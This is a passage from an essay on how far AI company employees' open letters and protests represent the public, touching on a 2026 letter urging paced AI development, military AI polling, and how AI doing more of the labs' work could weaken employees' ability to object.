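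On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would allow countries to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay with a similar title. The employees may have influenced him, although he may have been planning to call for one anyway.

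Nobody elected the employees who signed, and they aren't typical of those who did not. Companies chose them for their skills, and many own shares whose value depends on AI's success. People who expect AI to advance quickly, as Anthropic's staff do, will also care more about its pace.

Employees' views on military AI don't always match public opinion. Polls suggest that the Google and OpenAI staff who supported Anthropic in February 2026 held the more popular view, but the Google staff who opposed Maven in 2018 probably did not. In all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed in 2026, people on average rated even using AI to identify air strike targets as more appropriate than not. Opinion may have changed since 2018, but it would be hard to argue that a company had to leave Maven because the public wanted it to.

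Employees are another group of insiders, with their own interests. They can still be useful to the public, because they know things that outsiders don't and often disagree with their managers. A letter from 1,100 of them is good evidence that people close to the technology are worried, and a legislator could reasonably ask some of them to testify. The letter is much weaker evidence of what the legislator's constituents want.

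Employees' influence also depends on companies needing them. O'Keefe worries that a government staffed by AI would lose the civil servants who might refuse to take part in an abuse, and the same could happen inside AI companies. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. If it takes over more of the work, fewer employees will see enough to object, and a company will lose less when those who do object resign.
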